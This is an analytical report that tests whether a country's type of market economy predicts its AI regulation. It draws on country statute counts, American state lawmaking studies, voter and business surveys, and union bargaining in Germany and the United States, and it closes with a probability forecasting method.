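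Ireland shows the problem most clearly. Hall and Soskice class it as a liberal market economy, but it has the same AI Act as Germany because both are in the EU, so we can't observe what rules it would have adopted on its own.

The mistake of counting each EU member separately greatly changes the result. Seven of Hall and Soskice's coordinated economies are in the EU (Germany, Austria, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Adding Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Korea makes eleven, of which eight have a binding general AI statute. Of the six liberal economies, only Ireland has one. If nine statutes were assigned at random among these 17 countries, at least eight would fall in the coordinated group only 4.3 per cent of the time, which most journals would accept as statistically significant. Counting the EU, including Ireland, as a single coordinated economy leaves two statutes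 among five coordinated economies and none among five liberal ones. Random assignment would put both statutes in the coordinated group 22 per cent of the time.

A comparison inside the EU would hold the AI Act constant and look only at what countries add to it. Germany, Austria and the Netherlands give works councils a right of consent over systems that monitor staff, while Denmark and Ireland both score 0 for workers' say. But Ireland has been the only liberal economy in the EU since Britain left. Even if Ireland had the weakest rules of all eight countries, there would be a one in eight probability of that happening by chance.

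Regime type could still matter indirectly if coordinated economies pushed the whole EU towards strict rules, as Vogel found for environmental standards. The evidence from the AI Act is mixed. In November 2023, Germany joined France and Italy in arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the largest AI models. Schwab and colleagues find that Germany and France add only non-binding measures to EU law on general-purpose AI. Both examples concern companies that build models, so they are weaker evidence about rules for deployers.

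### Nine countries outside the EU

The cleaner test leaves out the EU and checks which of the remaining coordinated and liberal economies have a general AI law in force that imposes specific duties on firms, with penalties for breaking them. Hall and Soskice classify Japan, Switzerland and Norway as coordinated, and Korea is a fourth if it counts as coordinated. The five liberal economies are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

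Only Korea passes the test. Japan's 2025 act describes responsibilities for developers, providers and business users but sets no penalties for failing to meet them, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. Norway is still preparing its AI law. Switzerland has no overarching AI law, and its government plans to consult in spring 2027 on draft legislation covering transparency, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

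The count is therefore one of four coordinated economies and none of five liberal ones. If the single statute had landed at random, it would have had four chances in nine of falling in the coordinated group, which is 4/9 or 0.44. When there are k statutes and all of them are in coordinated economies, the general formula is

P = C(4, k) / C(9, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k countries from n. For two statutes, this gives 6/36.

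| How the forecaster counts | Coordinated | Liberal | Probability under chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea as coordinated | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.44 |
| Korea left out | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | no test possible |
| Korea as liberal | 0 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 1 |
| Korea as coordinated, Japan's act also counts | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| The same, once Norway has its law | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.05 |

Each way of treating Korea is defensible, because the country is missing from Hall and Soskice's list and resembles the United States in union membership and bargaining coverage. Classifying Korea as liberal makes the only statute in the sample contradict the theory, while excluding it leaves no statute with which to test the theory. Norway's law will be the EU's AI Act, so Galton's problem would return and weaken the apparently strong support for the theory in the last row.

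A likelihood ratio shows how much the same evidence should change a forecaster's confidence in the theory. The assumption most favourable to the theory is that each coordinated economy has a 25 per cent chance of passing such a law and liberal ones have none. The chance that Korea alone would have one is then 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.105. If all nine countries had the same one-in-nine chance, it would be (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 0.043. The ratio is about 2.4, which would move a forecaster from even odds to about 70 per cent confidence in the theory. That is an upper limit, because the rates in both calculations were chosen to fit the data.

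Strictness scores support the theory slightly more than statutes do. Three of the four coordinated economies outside the EU score 9 or more, compared with one of the five liberal ones, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 17 per cent of the time. Norway, Switzerland and Britain owe their scores largely to EU-style data protection law. Without them, only Korea and Japan remain to compare with four liberal economies, and the probability rises to 33 per cent.

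### Rival predictors

Other features of these nine countries predict their scores about as well as regime type does.

| Predictor | Which countries should be strict | Right, out of nine | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of economy | coordinated economies | 7 | Japan, United Kingdom |
| EU data protection law | those that apply it or have a similar law | 8 | Korea |
| Legal tradition | civil-law countries | 7 | Japan, United Kingdom |
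| Federalism | countries without a federal system | 6 | Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland |
| AI industry | those without the leading developers | 5 | Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand |

Guessing "loose" for every country would get five right, so the industry predictor adds nothing. With only nine countries, a lead of one or two correct answers isn't meaningful. EU data protection law has an unfair advantage as a predictor because the coding sheet awards points for exactly the duties the law contains. The law shows where a country's points come from, but it doesn't explain why Britain kept it after leaving the EU or why Switzerland adopted a similar one.

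Norway is the best case for separating the EU's influence from that of national institutions. In October 2026, the government and eight labour and employer organisations signed an agreement on AI at work that runs to the end of 2029. Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026) reports that the agreement emphasises employee participation and sets up a group to oversee the work. This is what Hall and Soskice would expect of a coordinated economy. But the agreement is mainly a commitment to cooperate and, like Denmark's national agreement, earns no points for strictness.

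Norway's binding rules will come from the EU instead. The government consulted on a draft AI law in June 2025 and missed its target of late summer 2026. The law firm BAHR reports in *The EU AI Act* that the government now hopes to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027, and thinks the law is unlikely to apply before the middle of that year. In October 2026 Norway also began consulting on the EU's postponements, which it had no vote in adopting (Teige 2026, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*). The EU Act already applies to some Norwegian firms, such as asset managers whose AI systems produce investment decisions for EU funds.

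A large AI industry should lead to looser rules if its owners can influence the government. The theoretical paper *AI regulation* describes how companies that locate in a lenient jurisdiction can share the resulting profits with it, which gives it a reason to stay lenient. American federal policy fits this account, but California, which is home to most of the leading developers and will score 10 in January, fits it badly. China doesn't fit either. It produced 15 notable AI models in 2023, compared with 61 in the United States and 21 in the EU, according to figures cited by Tonev (2024) in *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation*. It also adopted binding rules earlier than the United States did. The theory is also more plausible for rules on building models than for rules on using them, because a duty on an employer in Ohio costs an AI company money only if the employer buys less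 software.

Legal tradition cannot be separated from regime type in this sample. All five liberal economies have mainly common-law systems, in which courts develop much of the law through individual cases, and all four coordinated ones have systems based more on written codes. Quebec is a partial test because it has civil law inside a liberal, mostly common-law country, and it scores 13 against 5 for federal Canada. However, Quebec is also more unionised than the rest of Canada and has more generous family benefits. Louisiana, the American state with a civil-law tradition, has no comparable AI law. The coding sheet may also exaggerate the difference because it leaves out general law.

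Federalism seems to affect which level of government makes AI rules more than how many rules there are. National AI bills have stalled in Canada and the United States, while Quebec, Ontario, Illinois and Colorado have passed their own rules. The American states are therefore worth examining separately.

### Why some American states regulate more

American states share national labour law, federal social insurance and a financial system. No state has German-style works councils. Regime type therefore barely varies across the 50 states and can't explain why their AI rules differ.

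From January, US states' scores range from 5 in most states to 12 in Colorado. That 7-point gap is larger than the gap between regime types outside the EU, where coordinated economies average 9.75 and liberal ones, excluding New Zealand, average 6.75. Even if New Zealand scored zero, the gap between the two averages would be less than 4.5 points.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, found that party, age and income are associated with AI lawmaking in the states. The researchers collected 385 AI bills from January 2023 to October 2025 and sorted them into three themes: protecting individuals, making information trustworthy, and setting up systems of governance. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome rather than estimating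 each condition's separate effect.

Many bills went with either a young population and a Democratic-leaning electorate, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. States with few bills were Republican-leaning, or older and poorer, or older with a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that a state needs both money and political will to regulate. They find that politics mattered more than money for bills that protect individuals, which are the closest to deployment regulation.

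The study defines high activity as introducing any AI bill and low activity as introducing none, but every state introduced at least one, so it must have used a different cutoff. It places Virginia among states with a Republican governor in one result and a Democratic governor in another. Its 385 bills over almost three years must be a selection, because other trackers counted more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 alone. It also measures bills introduced, many of which don't become law. Virginia's governor vetoed a broad AI bill in 2025, while Republican-led Texas and Utah have enacted AI laws.

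An earlier study supports the finding about party with better evidence. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines state AI legislation from 2018 to August 2022 and more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators on 32 bills. States under Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI policies. Liberal and Democratic legislators were more likely to vote for bills that protect consumers, but votes on bills to promote the AI industry did not divide clearly by party. Two studies with different data and methods have therefore found that party matters for the rules that bind deployers.

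Parinandi and colleagues also found less AI lawmaking where unemployment and inflation were higher. They suggest that legislators didn't want to look inattentive to people's jobs. If that is right, job losses could make AI legislation less likely, contrary to what a forecaster might assume. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, and inflation peaked in 2022, the last year of the data. The results may partly reflect when legislatures were busy with other things. All the votes took place before ChatGPT made AI a prominent public issue.

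Unions are another possible explanation, since Democratic states tend to have more union members. Colorado is evidence against it, because it passed the broadest deployment law of any state even though its share of union members was below the national average.

### Japan's light rules

Japan is the clearest counterexample to the prediction that coordinated economies regulate strictly. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the Cabinet Office published in July, repeats the government's aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The plan presents AI as an answer to population decline and labour shortages, warns that Japan is falling behind in using it, and reports that 180,000 government employees are using AI. A government facing labour shortages has less reason to fear that software will replace workers, but Korea, whose population is also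 ageing fast, has stricter rules.

Japan's official guidelines for business were still voluntary in April 2026. Clifford Chance's *Still No Fines, Still No Mandates* (2026) advises firms to follow them anyway, partly because ignoring them could count against directors after an accident. This is one way guidance can affect firms more than a score of 2 implies.

Japan's rules are becoming stricter, but not for deployers. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). An outline from earlier that month, reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), covers providers of advanced AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. These providers, including foreign ones, would have to take safety measures and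 report to the government, but would face penalties only for defying a reporting duty or an order. Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) puts the maximum penalties at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison.

If the bill passes, a forecaster who counts AI statutes with penalties could classify Japan as strict, which would lower the probability in the test from 0.44 to 0.17. The theory would look more accurate, but the change would not be evidence about deployment rules, because a Japanese employer that ranks job applicants with software would have no new duties.

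### American controls on frontier models

The United States is a hard case for the opposite reason. It is a liberal economy with few federal rules on using AI, but in 2026 it intervened forcefully in the release of the most advanced models.

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

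None of this adds to the American strictness score, since a bank that scores loan applicants with an older model has the same duties as before. Still, anyone who used regime type to forecast AI policy in general would have wrongly expected the federal government to leave developers alone.

The American government could act quickly because existing export control powers let the executive restrict a technology on security grounds without a new vote in Congress. Similarly, German courts used old taxi law against Uber. In both cases, existing powers mattered more than enthusiasm for new rules. The American controls could also end as quickly as they began, since they depend on decisions by one administration.

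Japan and the United States have different types of economy, but both moved towards controlling frontier models within six months of each other. Fear of cyberattacks and other security threats explains this better than labour market institutions do. A forecaster should therefore predict rules on frontier models separately from rules on deployment, and give regime type almost no weight for frontier models.

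### Published comparisons of AI governance

Several researchers have linked types of economy to AI policy. Tonev applies the varieties-of-capitalism framework to the United States and China, adding a "state-permeated" type for China. China adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, while the United States relied more on voluntary commitments by companies. Tonev finds that these approaches match the two countries' economic models.

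Two cases are too few to show that the economic model caused the match. China is also a one-party state that controls public speech, and several of its rules require online services to promote official values. Political control explains such rules at least as well as economic structure does. The comparison can illustrate the theory and suggest what to look for in other countries.

Kumar and colleagues coded 24 policy documents from 2018 to 2025 for how each government allocates social risks, organises regulatory authority, deals with labour and builds ethics into institutions. They identify five models: rights-based (the EU), market-driven (the United States), state-centric (China), developmental (India) and hybrid (Australia, Japan and Singapore). They attribute the differences to long-standing political and economic institutions.

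Four of the five models contain a single jurisdiction, so the typology mostly labels individual cases. The only group with several members includes both Australia, a liberal economy, and Japan, a coordinated one, which counts against regime type as a predictor. The study can show that governments using similar ethical language still differ in enforcement and social protection. To test whether institutions cause those differences, it would need to classify countries by their institutions first, then check the prediction on documents not used to build the categories.

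Studies of national strategies include many more countries, but they measure what governments emphasise rather than what they require. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* finds twelve objectives across national strategies, with national security most prominent in those of the United States, China and aligned countries. This also suggests that geopolitical rivalry shapes AI policy in very different types of economies.

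*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, 2026) scores the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including regulation, growth and the workforce, and sorts the countries into four clusters. The table shows the clusters for Korea and the countries that Hall and Soskice classify.

| Cluster | Coordinated economies | Liberal economies |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation | Germany, Korea | Canada, New Zealand |
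| Growth, climate and data | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Sweden | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Ireland |
| Economy and public services | Japan | none |
| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland | none |

Two of the eight coordinated economies are in the cluster that emphasises ethics and regulation, compared with two of the six liberal ones. Coordinated economies are therefore slightly less likely to write that kind of strategy, but the numbers are too small to mean much. Denmark and the United States share a cluster, even though Denmark scores 13 for strictness and the American federal government scores 5.

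A country's cluster can also depend on which document the researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map. The United States had the same type of economy when both documents were published.

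## What voters, unions and employers want from AI rules

A country's type of economy could still influence its AI rules in a way that a count of statutes misses. Its institutions might shape what people want from the rules, and might also affect whose wishes count. Surveys give little support to the first idea. German, British and American voters ask for much the same things, and businesses in the EU prefer looser rules than unions and campaigners do. The second idea has more support. German employees keep their legal rights over workplace software when unions and employers disagree, while American unions have to win each rule separately.

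### From wishes to rules

The political scientists Chauhan and Perera (2024), in *Artificial intelligence: promises, perils—and political economy*, argue that explaining AI regulation requires knowing how the preferences of workers and firms add up to a decision, and which institutions constrain the process. The same preferences can lead to different rules under different institutions. Suppose most employees of a bank want limits on software that grades their phone calls, and the managers want no limits. In Munich the works council can refuse its consent and take the dispute to a conciliation board. In Ohio, where the bank probably has no union, the employees' wishes matter only if a legislature takes them up.

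Chauhan and Perera propose this for research but don't test it. They point out that AI affects well-paid people in non-routine jobs, who were mostly unaffected by earlier machines. Unions in Germany and the United States have traditionally been strongest among factory workers and public employees, so an institution that passed on the demands of car workers may pass on less of what accountants and programmers want.

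*Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* uses a mathematical model of elections in which two parties compete on how far to limit automation and how to share out the money it saves. If automation is very productive, both parties allow all of it and distribute the whole gain among the working population. If the gain is small, they restrict automation to protect higher-skilled workers, including the worker in the middle of the skill range whose vote decides the election, and give the vulnerable nothing. The choice between compensation and restriction therefore depends on how productive the technology is, and the welfare regime plays no part. Recent progress in AI would point towards compensation, but the model assumes that AI displaces lower-skilled workers most, an assumption Chauhan and Perera question.

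### Voters in Germany, Britain and the United States

The best evidence on voters comes from an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents first rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals and picked the better one in each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Randomizing these features let the researchers measure how much each one affected people's choices.

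| | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| Safety rather than innovation | +21.0 | +22.2 | +16.8 |
| Government rather than technology firms | +5.7 | +5.2 | +2.8 |
| International rather than national rules | +4.2 | +3.4 | +0.4 |

The last three rows give the percentage-point change in how often people chose a proposal. By these estimates, Germans choose a national proposal with government-written rules about 40 per cent of the time if it aims at innovation and 61 per cent of the time if it aims at safety. For Americans, the figures are 43 and 60 per cent.

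Support for regulation was higher in both liberal economies than in Germany, the only coordinated economy in the experiment. The gap between the United States and Germany was 0.10 points, barely outside the margin of error and small compared with the differences within countries. People over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than people under 35, and highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than people with little education, after allowing for other characteristics.

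When choosing between proposals, however, Germans preferred safety by 4 points more than Americans did and were keener on government rule-making. Both gaps are statistically significant. The British were almost identical to the Germans on both, so the countries don't divide by type of economy. American voters also want much stricter rules than they have. Lundgren and Tallberg find that the American approach, which relies on innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is the combination people like least, and that Americans too prefer designs that put safety first.

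A defender of the typology could reply that people judge regulation against what they already have. Americans may ask for more because they have little, and Germans may feel less need because EU law already protects them. Political scientists have found this pattern in other fields and call it thermostatic, because public demand for a policy falls as governments supply more of it. This pattern could explain the answers to the general question, but it would also make surveys of demand a poor way to predict a country's rules.

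The workplace part of the experiment is the closest to deployment rules. Respondents first read that AI was replacing people in call centres, warehouses, accounting, translation and programming, and that it could also raise productivity. Across all seven countries, people were 12.1 points more likely to choose a workplace proposal if it aimed at safety, about the same effect as in policing and warfare. Whether governments or technology firms wrote the workplace rules made a difference of only 0.6 points (standard error 0.7), whereas people clearly preferred governments to write the rules for policing and warfare.

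Lundgren and Tallberg show the workplace results for individual countries in a graph and describe them in words. Safety came out ahead in every country, by the smallest margin in China and India, and Brazilians and South Africans slightly preferred firms to governments. The paper doesn't single out Germany, Britain or the United States as unusual. No proposal offered the options on which countries actually differ, such as a works council's consent, human review or help for people who lose their jobs, and the private alternative to government was a technology firm, not an agreement between an employer and a union. Even with exact figures, the experiment therefore couldn't show whether Germans value codetermination, the right of employees to share in a firm's decisions, more than Americans do.

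The samples also have problems. About 39 per cent of respondents failed an attention check, although the results hold when they are excluded. Only 3 per cent of the British sample had a low level of education, so some of those respondents' answers carry more than sixteen times the normal weight.

People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favored safety 8.5 points less than people with none of these, and favored government over firms 8.6 points more. If lawmakers think like other well-off professionals, they will put less weight on safety than their voters do. Left-right ideology made little difference to what people wanted in the pooled results from seven countries, whereas American state legislators have split by party in votes on AI consumer protection. The pooling could hide a similar split among American voters.

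### Do welfare states shape what people want?

*Welfare models and AI regulation* (Fel, Kozak and colleagues, 2025) directly tests Esping-Andersen's classification with a survey of university students in Britain and Poland. British students favoured decentralised rules that leave more to individuals, which the paper links to Britain's liberal welfare state. Polish students preferred a balance between the state and other actors, which the paper links to a "post-socialist" model.

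The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Britain and Poland also differ in EU membership, experience of communism and much else. Esping-Andersen didn't classify Poland, and none of his three types is post-socialist. Students also represent voters poorly, since few of them have had a career that software could disrupt. Fel and colleagues found that age affected views on the role of the state. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, among adults of all ages, the British preferred government to technology firms about as strongly as Germans did.

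The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a YouGov poll of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, including Germany, Britain, Austria and Poland. On average, a third of people saw generative AI as an opportunity for jobs, a third as a threat and a third as both. The same social groups disagreed in each country, despite large differences in wages, labour markets and welfare.

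Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35 per cent of continental Europeans. This is the first result that separates the liberal economies from the rest, and it goes against the forecast that they want loose rules. Between 41 and 45 per cent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits, so opinion there could still change considerably.

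Americans may worry more partly because they have less support if they lose their jobs. Gingrich and Wu (2024) tested this idea in a preliminary memo, *Comparative political economy of technology adoption*, by checking whether workers in similar jobs feel safer where institutions protect them. They combined a European survey of working conditions with a 2020 OECD survey to compare 13 countries. American and Canadian workers were more worried about losing their jobs to technology, especially professionals. But after controlling for other factors, most differences between countries weren't statistically significant, and neither the generosity of unemployment benefits nor job quality predicted how worried workers were.

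The same memo casts doubt on the basic claim that factory workers in coordinated economies have better jobs. Nordic and Dutch factory workers reported using their skills more and having more say over their work, but German, Austrian and Belgian ones scored below workers in Britain, Ireland and France. Gingrich and Wu call their method very crude. They had no direct measure of technology at work, and they gave the United States and Canada the average job-quality scores of Britain and Ireland because the European survey didn't cover North America.

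The OECD's 2024 Risks that Matter survey is relevant to whether generous compensation reduces support for restricting technology. It asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely AI was to take their job within five years, and which policies they would support. About 35 per cent thought it likely or very likely, with little difference by education. The share was more than half in Korea and about a fifth in Austria, both of which count as coordinated in the tests above.

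| Policy | Support among people who expect AI to take their job | Support among other people |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Retraining | about 53% | over 60% |
| Higher unemployment benefit | about half | about half |

Where social spending was high, people who feared for their jobs were less likely than elsewhere to ask for more benefits or a basic income, but just as likely to support a robot tax. Generous welfare therefore seems to satisfy the demand for compensation without reducing the demand for restriction. This conflicts with American evidence that workers who received Trade Adjustment Assistance asked for fewer tariffs.

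The American evidence deserves more weight on this point because it shows people actually petitioning for tariffs, while agreeing with a robot tax in a survey commits respondents to nothing. The survey analysis also measures welfare by total social spending, most of which goes to pensions and health care. Esping-Andersen rejected that measure.

Fear for one's own job is not a strong source of demand for AI rules. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which some people read news about technology's effect on jobs, in some cases jobs like their own. Support for regulation rose only modestly on average, but strongly among people who knew more about technology. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution or vote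 for the left, and more likely to vote for the mainstream right. Many of them are well paid and may expect to gain from AI, but their politics could change if their prospects worsen.

### What businesses asked for

In 2020, before drafting the AI Act, the European Commission invited comments on its plans. Researchers later analysed 505 submissions from organisations in the EU, 201 of them from companies or business associations. Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). They did the same for six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability. The table gives the average scores, adjusted for other differences between the organisations.

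| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated binding requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on the requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Businesses based in countries with strong AI industries wanted looser rules than those in countries with weak ones, by about 0.3 points, and the gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in the countries with strong industries. That supports the idea that the strength of a country's AI industry matters, although it was a poor predictor of the rules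 themselves. These results can't be used to compare types of economy, because Ireland was the only liberal economy left in the EU.

Later lobbying was tougher than these scores suggest. It is easier to call human oversight important before its costs are spelled out. When the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter against it. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The heads of the German technology companies Siemens and SAP wanted a more thorough revision. German manufacturers were among the Act's strongest critics, as Hall and Soskice's reasoning about governments and their exporters would suggest, although most people would expect a coordinated economy to favor such a law.

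The companies got much of what they asked for when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Króliński notes in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that the package also changed how the Act is enforced. The practical delays the EU cited were real, so the letters may not have been decisive.

Voters did not ask for the delay. An April 2025 survey by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, found that people in countries including the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and Japan did not want weaker AI rules. In the University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025), Sophie Morosoli says governments are easing rules at the risk of citizens' rights. Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models. Parker (2025), in *Great (public)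 expectations*, writes that the government has since chosen a lighter approach, although the public favours stricter binding controls. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for such controls, but Lundgren and Tallberg's British results are consistent with Parker's account of public opinion.

Governments have moved away from what voters prefer both in a liberal economy outside the EU and in the mostly coordinated economies inside it. AI has rarely decided an election, and companies follow the details of regulation much more closely than voters do.

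### Germany's dispute over codetermination

In Germany in 2026, the argument was more about who decides inside the firm than about the AI Act. In September, employers proposed restricting and speeding up works councils' involvement in certain cases, so that managers could act more freely in a crisis or a restructuring, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, rejected the idea and objected to treating works councils as a "nice-to-have" (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026).

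This proposal matters for AI, although its stated purpose was wider. When software takes over part of a department's work, the firm often restructures, and the works council negotiates how the firm does this and what departing employees receive. A law that shortened those talks would not change Germany's strictness score if works councils kept their right of consent over monitoring software. But it would reduce Germany's governance capacity, because works councils would have less time to find out what a system does and less power to bargain over it.

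The unions want procedures more than prohibitions. In November the services union ver.di and the Fraunhofer IAO, a research institute for work organisation, published ten joint principles for designing work with AI. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) presents them as a way to combine innovation with employees' interests by involving employees. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* makes the business case that firms with codetermination do better at going digital. But the foundation belongs to the union movement, and successful firms may simply have the means to maintain good relations with their staff. The foundation also warns that "EU Inc.", a planned EU-wide company form, threatens codetermination.

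In December the main German union and employer federations, the DGB and the BDA, published a joint position on AI. They agreed on the opportunities it offers the economy but not on the role of codetermination, according to the headline of the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). Hall and Soskice expected organisations that meet regularly to agree on both the diagnosis of a new problem and the response. The DGB and the BDA agreed on the diagnosis but not on the response, because the response would determine how much power each side has.

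Deadlock over reform favours the unions for now, because Germany's Works Constitution Act stays as it is and employers still need consent for monitoring software. In the United States, the same deadlock would leave employers free to install what they like. Regime type affects AI rules most clearly by determining, through decades-old laws, what happens when the two sides can't agree. It is therefore likely to predict how long old rules last better than it predicts new ones.

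Most private-sector employees in Germany don't have a works council. Klengel (2026), who directs the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's institute for labour law, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that standards covering more than a single company will soon be essential. That even a supporter of works councils sees a need for broader standards suggests that Germany's advantage in workplace enforcement is narrower than the law implies.

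### American unions between contracts and state laws

Because the United States has no works councils, American unions bargain over AI where they already represent workers. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that barred studios from making them use AI and required studios to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. In 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract that keeps fully automated terminals out of their ports until 2030.

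The dockworkers' clause is stricter than anything in German works council law, where a conciliation board can approve a system over the council's objection. A union with no formal role in management's decisions has reason to write the limit into the contract while it has the power to strike, whereas a German works council can expect to be consulted again the next year. Institutions may therefore shape the form that demands take, though the evidence is a handful of prominent cases. Dockworkers and screenwriters can stop an industry within days, but few other American workers can, and most have no collective agreement.

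State legislatures offer wider coverage, but a governor can veto their bills. In Democratic California, unions have won majorities in both houses for bills that Governor Newsom then vetoed, siding with industry. In 2025 he vetoed a bill on software that disciplines and dismisses workers, which the state's labour federation had backed. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, twice got a bill through the legislature that would have required a human in heavy self-driving trucks, and he vetoed it in 2023 and again in 2024.

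New York went further for its own staff with a law, signed in December 2024, that makes state agencies review and publish their use of automated systems and protects state employees from losing hours or duties to AI. The law is a rare example of a government limiting a technology partly to protect jobs, and it comes from a liberal economy. Its job protections cover only public employees, whose employer doesn't face foreign competition. About a fifth of New York's workforce belongs to a union.

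Unions also have to defend the power of states to pass AI laws. In July 2025 they were among the opponents of a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing such laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop. President Trump reopened the question in December 2025 by ordering court challenges to state AI laws.

Some American reformers want to copy parts of the German system. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* presents as models Germany's data protection law and its division of bargaining between unions, which negotiate for a company or an industry, and works councils, which negotiate separate agreements for a workplace. Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, proposes bargaining over AI for whole industries, including ones with few union members, such as programming and finance. The proposal is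 modelled on California's Fast Food Council, which includes both workers and employers and can set binding standards for pay, conditions and safety. Fast food workers and the service employees' union supported the state law that created the council.

Klengel and Ramamurti thus want something similar, namely standards that bind every employer in an industry. Germany's labour ministry can already impose such standards by extending a collective agreement to firms that never signed it. But the union and the employers' association have to apply together, so employers who won't agree with the unions about codetermination can block this route as well.

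## Writing a forecast for one country

Germany has about a 4 per cent chance of giving works councils a new right of consent over AI by the end of 2028. The United States has about a 17 per cent chance of making employers report layoffs caused by AI. Both figures come from the procedure below and depend on judgements that another forecaster could reasonably make differently. Each starts from the country's own lawmaking record, which already reflects its institutions, so regime type doesn't change either figure.

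### From a question to a number

A forecast needs a question that anyone could settle later from public documents. "Will Germany get tougher on workplace AI?" is too vague. A better question is "By 31 December 2028, will Germany's Federal Law Gazette publish a statute giving works councils a new right of consent triggered by an employer's use of AI?" The wording should also say how to count near misses, such as a court ruling that widens an existing right.

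The next step is a base rate, meaning how often this kind of thing has happened in comparable cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 15 per cent of rich countries pass a certain kind of workplace rule in any two-year period, and the country in question is a coordinated market economy. The forecaster then needs a likelihood ratio, which is the share of coordinated economies among countries that passed such a rule, divided by their share among countries that didn't. If the ratio is 1.5, the calculation runs through the odds:

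0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176

0.176 × 1.5 = 0.265

0.265 / (1 + 0.265) = 0.21

Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the forecast from 15 to 21 per cent. Multiplying the probability by 1.5 would give 22.5 per cent, which is close, but the same method would turn 70 per cent into 105 per cent, which is impossible.

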